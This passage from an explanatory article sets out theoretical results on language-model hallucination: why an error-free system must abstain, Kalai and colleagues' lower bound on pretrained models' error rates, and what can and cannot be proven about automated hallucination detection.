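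- If F answers "yes" to R, then R is false. The axioms can disprove it, because a proof can follow F's calculation step by step. F should therefore have answered "no".
- If F answers "no" or abstains, then R is true, and a proof that follows F's calculation proves it. F should therefore have answered "yes".

If the axioms are consistent, F fails either way, so it can't exist. A system that never gives a wrong answer must therefore abstain on some statements that the axioms settle. It must abstain on infinitely many of them, because if only finitely many answers were missing, a programmer could add them by hand.

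A program that doesn't have to finish can do better by searching through all possible proofs until it finds one that proves or disproves the statement. It answers correctly whenever such a proof exists and runs forever when none does. With a deadline, it will have to abstain on some statements that it would have answered with more time.

The limit applies only to subjects as rich as full arithmetic. In arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, a program can determine whether any statement is true. Xu and colleagues note in their early version that the time required can still grow extremely fast with the length of the statement. A fast model would therefore make mistakes unless it abstained on the hard cases. Imamura's theorem is about the worst case and gives no estimate of how often a real chatbot would need to abstain.

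### How many errors pretraining leaves

The lower bound on errors that Kalai and colleagues prove applies most directly to models fresh from pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text:

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The terms are as follows:

- **V and E** are the sets of valid texts and errors. Every plausible text belongs to one of them, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each.
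- **err** is the probability that the model generates a text in E.
- **err_iiv** is the error rate of a classifier made from the model ("iiv" is short for "is it valid"). Half of the texts it has to classify come from the same distribution as the training data, which has no errors, and the other half are random members of E. It classifies a text as valid if the model's probability of generating that text is above 1/|E|.
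- **δ** is a measure of calibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the texts above this threshold and the total probability of the same texts in the training distribution.

The training data are only a sample from the training distribution, so the distribution can include a birthday that the model never saw. Suppose the model has never seen a certain person's birthday, and generates each of 365 dates with equal probability. One date is valid and 364 are errors. Each date has a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. It is right about the errors but wrong about the true date, which makes up half of the texts it has to classify, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is therefore

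$$2 \times \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{364} - 0 = \frac{363}{364} \approx 99.7\%$$

The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also about 99.7%.

The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. If the classifier accepts an error, the model generates that error with a probability above 1/|E|. The same error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the texts to classify, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's. Below the threshold, each valid text has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they have at most |V|/|E|. The rest of the model's probability below the threshold falls on errors. A well-calibrated model puts about as much total probability below the threshold as the training distribution does.

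Calibration is what makes the errors unavoidable, as a variation on the example shows. Suppose "I don't know" is also a valid response, and the training distribution gives the true date 80% of the time and "I don't know" 20% of the time. Three models that have never seen the date would do as follows:

| Model | err_iiv | δ | Bound | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains 20% of the time, otherwise picks a random date | 40% | 0 | 79.5% | 79.8% |
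| Always abstains | 40% | 0.8 | below 0 | 0% |
| Always gives the same wrong date | 50.1% | 1 | below 0 | 100% |

The model that always abstains makes no errors, but it no longer matches the training text, so δ is large and the bound is useless. δ is also large for the model that always gives one wrong date, so a large δ isn't a sign of honesty.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. This stage aims to make the model better at predicting text, and a model that gave the texts above the threshold too much or too little total probability would predict better if that were adjusted. Later training can have other aims, and OpenAI's researchers write that "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models", meaning those that have had only pretraining. The bound therefore isn't a minimum hallucination rate for finished chatbots.

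Kalai and colleagues derive a rule of thumb for arbitrary facts from a more general version of this bound. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea comes from Turing, who used the share of things seen only once to estimate how much remained unseen. Capitals of countries appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. References to books and articles also tend to appear many times, but models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks are worse than databases at storing titles.

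Kalai and colleagues avoid "definitional tangles" over borderline cases by assuming that someone has already sorted every text into V or E. The theorem holds however the texts are sorted, but the error rates depend on the sorting. If "I don't know" belonged to E, a model that always abstains would have an error rate of 100% instead of 0%. A hedged wrong answer such as "It might be 3 July" could go in either set, so the bound can't settle whether hedging excuses an error.

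### Whether a program can detect hallucinations

Errors would matter less if a program could reliably detect them. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) proposes a model of detection in which a "world" is a set of true statements. The detector has a list of possible worlds but doesn't know which one is real. It sees true statements one at a time, and every true statement appears eventually. It can also check whether the language model would produce any given statement.

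After each statement, the detector guesses whether the model ever produces a false statement. It succeeds if its guesses are always right from some point on, even if it can never determine that it has reached that point.

An example shows how it can fail. The statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In world 1 only statement 1 is true, in world 2 only statements 1 and 2 are true, and so on. In one further world, all the statements are true. The language model asserts every statement, so it hallucinates in every world except the one where they are all true.

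Someone who wants to fool the detector can show it statement 1 repeatedly. World 1 might be real, so the detector must eventually guess that the model hallucinates. The person then shows statement 2 until the detector guesses this again, then statement 3, and so on forever. Every statement eventually appears, so all of them are true and the model doesn't hallucinate, but the detector has guessed infinitely many times that it does.

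Karbasi and colleagues prove that hallucinations can be detected from true statements alone exactly when a program could identify the real world from those statements. Earlier research had shown that such identification is impossible for most collections of worlds. The paper's example of an impossible case is mistaken, though this doesn't affect the theorem. The example's worlds are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. If the real world is the multiples of 2, the number 2 will eventually appear, and from then on the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen will be 2. A detector can therefore identify the world and check the model against it.

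Detection becomes possible for every such collection if the detector also sees false statements with correct labels. It only has to check whether the model asserts any statement labelled false. In the numbered example, if world 5 is real, statement 6 will eventually appear with the label "false", and the detector will find that the model asserts it. If every statement is true, no such label appears and the detector never reports a hallucination.

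This explains why labelled errors are so valuable, but the theorem assumes favourable conditions. The labels are all correct, they eventually cover every statement, and the detector has no deadline. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and whether it could cope with mistaken labels. The theorem is about whether a model ever hallucinates, while a user usually wants to know whether one particular answer is a hallucination. The detector also learns whatever definition of hallucination the labels follow.

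### What a model's internal activity can reveal

Karbasi and colleagues cite a study in which Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on a language model's internal activity, using sentences labelled true or false. The classifier did much better than methods based on the model's output probabilities. One might expect better classifiers of this kind to catch every hallucination eventually.

The main theorem of *Definability, Compression, and Truth in a Layered Account of Computation*, the preprint that defines hallucination relative to a contract, concerns detecting hallucinations from activation logs, which record a run's internal activity. No program that always finishes can both decide from every such log whether the run's assertion is a hallucination and trace its decision through the log, unless it calls the contract's evaluator or something equivalent, such as an oracle that solves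 the halting problem.

The preprint describes the proof as a diagonal argument that encodes the halting problem. A standard argument of this type would start with a model that replies to any program P with "P will eventually stop". The log contains P and a trivial calculation. A procedure that could determine from every log whether the reply was false could also determine which programs run forever, and Turing proved that no program can do this.

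That argument requires an evaluator that is right about every program, which is hard to reconcile with the contract's fixed decision window. Suppose the evaluator is an ordinary program with an hour to decide. It could run P for an hour and grade the assertion false if P hasn't stopped. Another program could take P from the log, run it for an hour and reach the same verdict. This is possible, although the theorem might exclude it as equivalent to calling the evaluator. The evaluator would need powers that no computer has to always give the true answer within the hour.

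For everyday facts, the log isn't enough for a simpler reason. When the chatbot answered that the Mill Lane bridge was open, its internal activity could have been exactly the same whether the bridge was open or shut. Even the most powerful computer couldn't have determined from the log alone whether the answer was true.

The theorem does not rule out detectors that work on a restricted set of questions. A program could do the evaluator's job for SimpleQA by storing all the answers, and for HalluWorld's grid by calculating them from the rules of the game. The theorem does rule out a detector that is right about every run, but not one that is right about 99% of the runs that occur in practice. It gives no minimum error rate, so only experiments can show how accurate such detectors can be.

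The prospects for detecting hallucinations also depend on how we define them. If a hallucination is a claim the source doesn't support, a detector checking a summarizer doesn't need to know anything about the outside world, because the summarizer's log includes the source. If a hallucination is a guess stated as fact, the detector has to assess how good the model's grounds for the claim were. The model's activity may well differ between recalling a famous person's birthday and guessing one it doesn't know, even when the guess is right.
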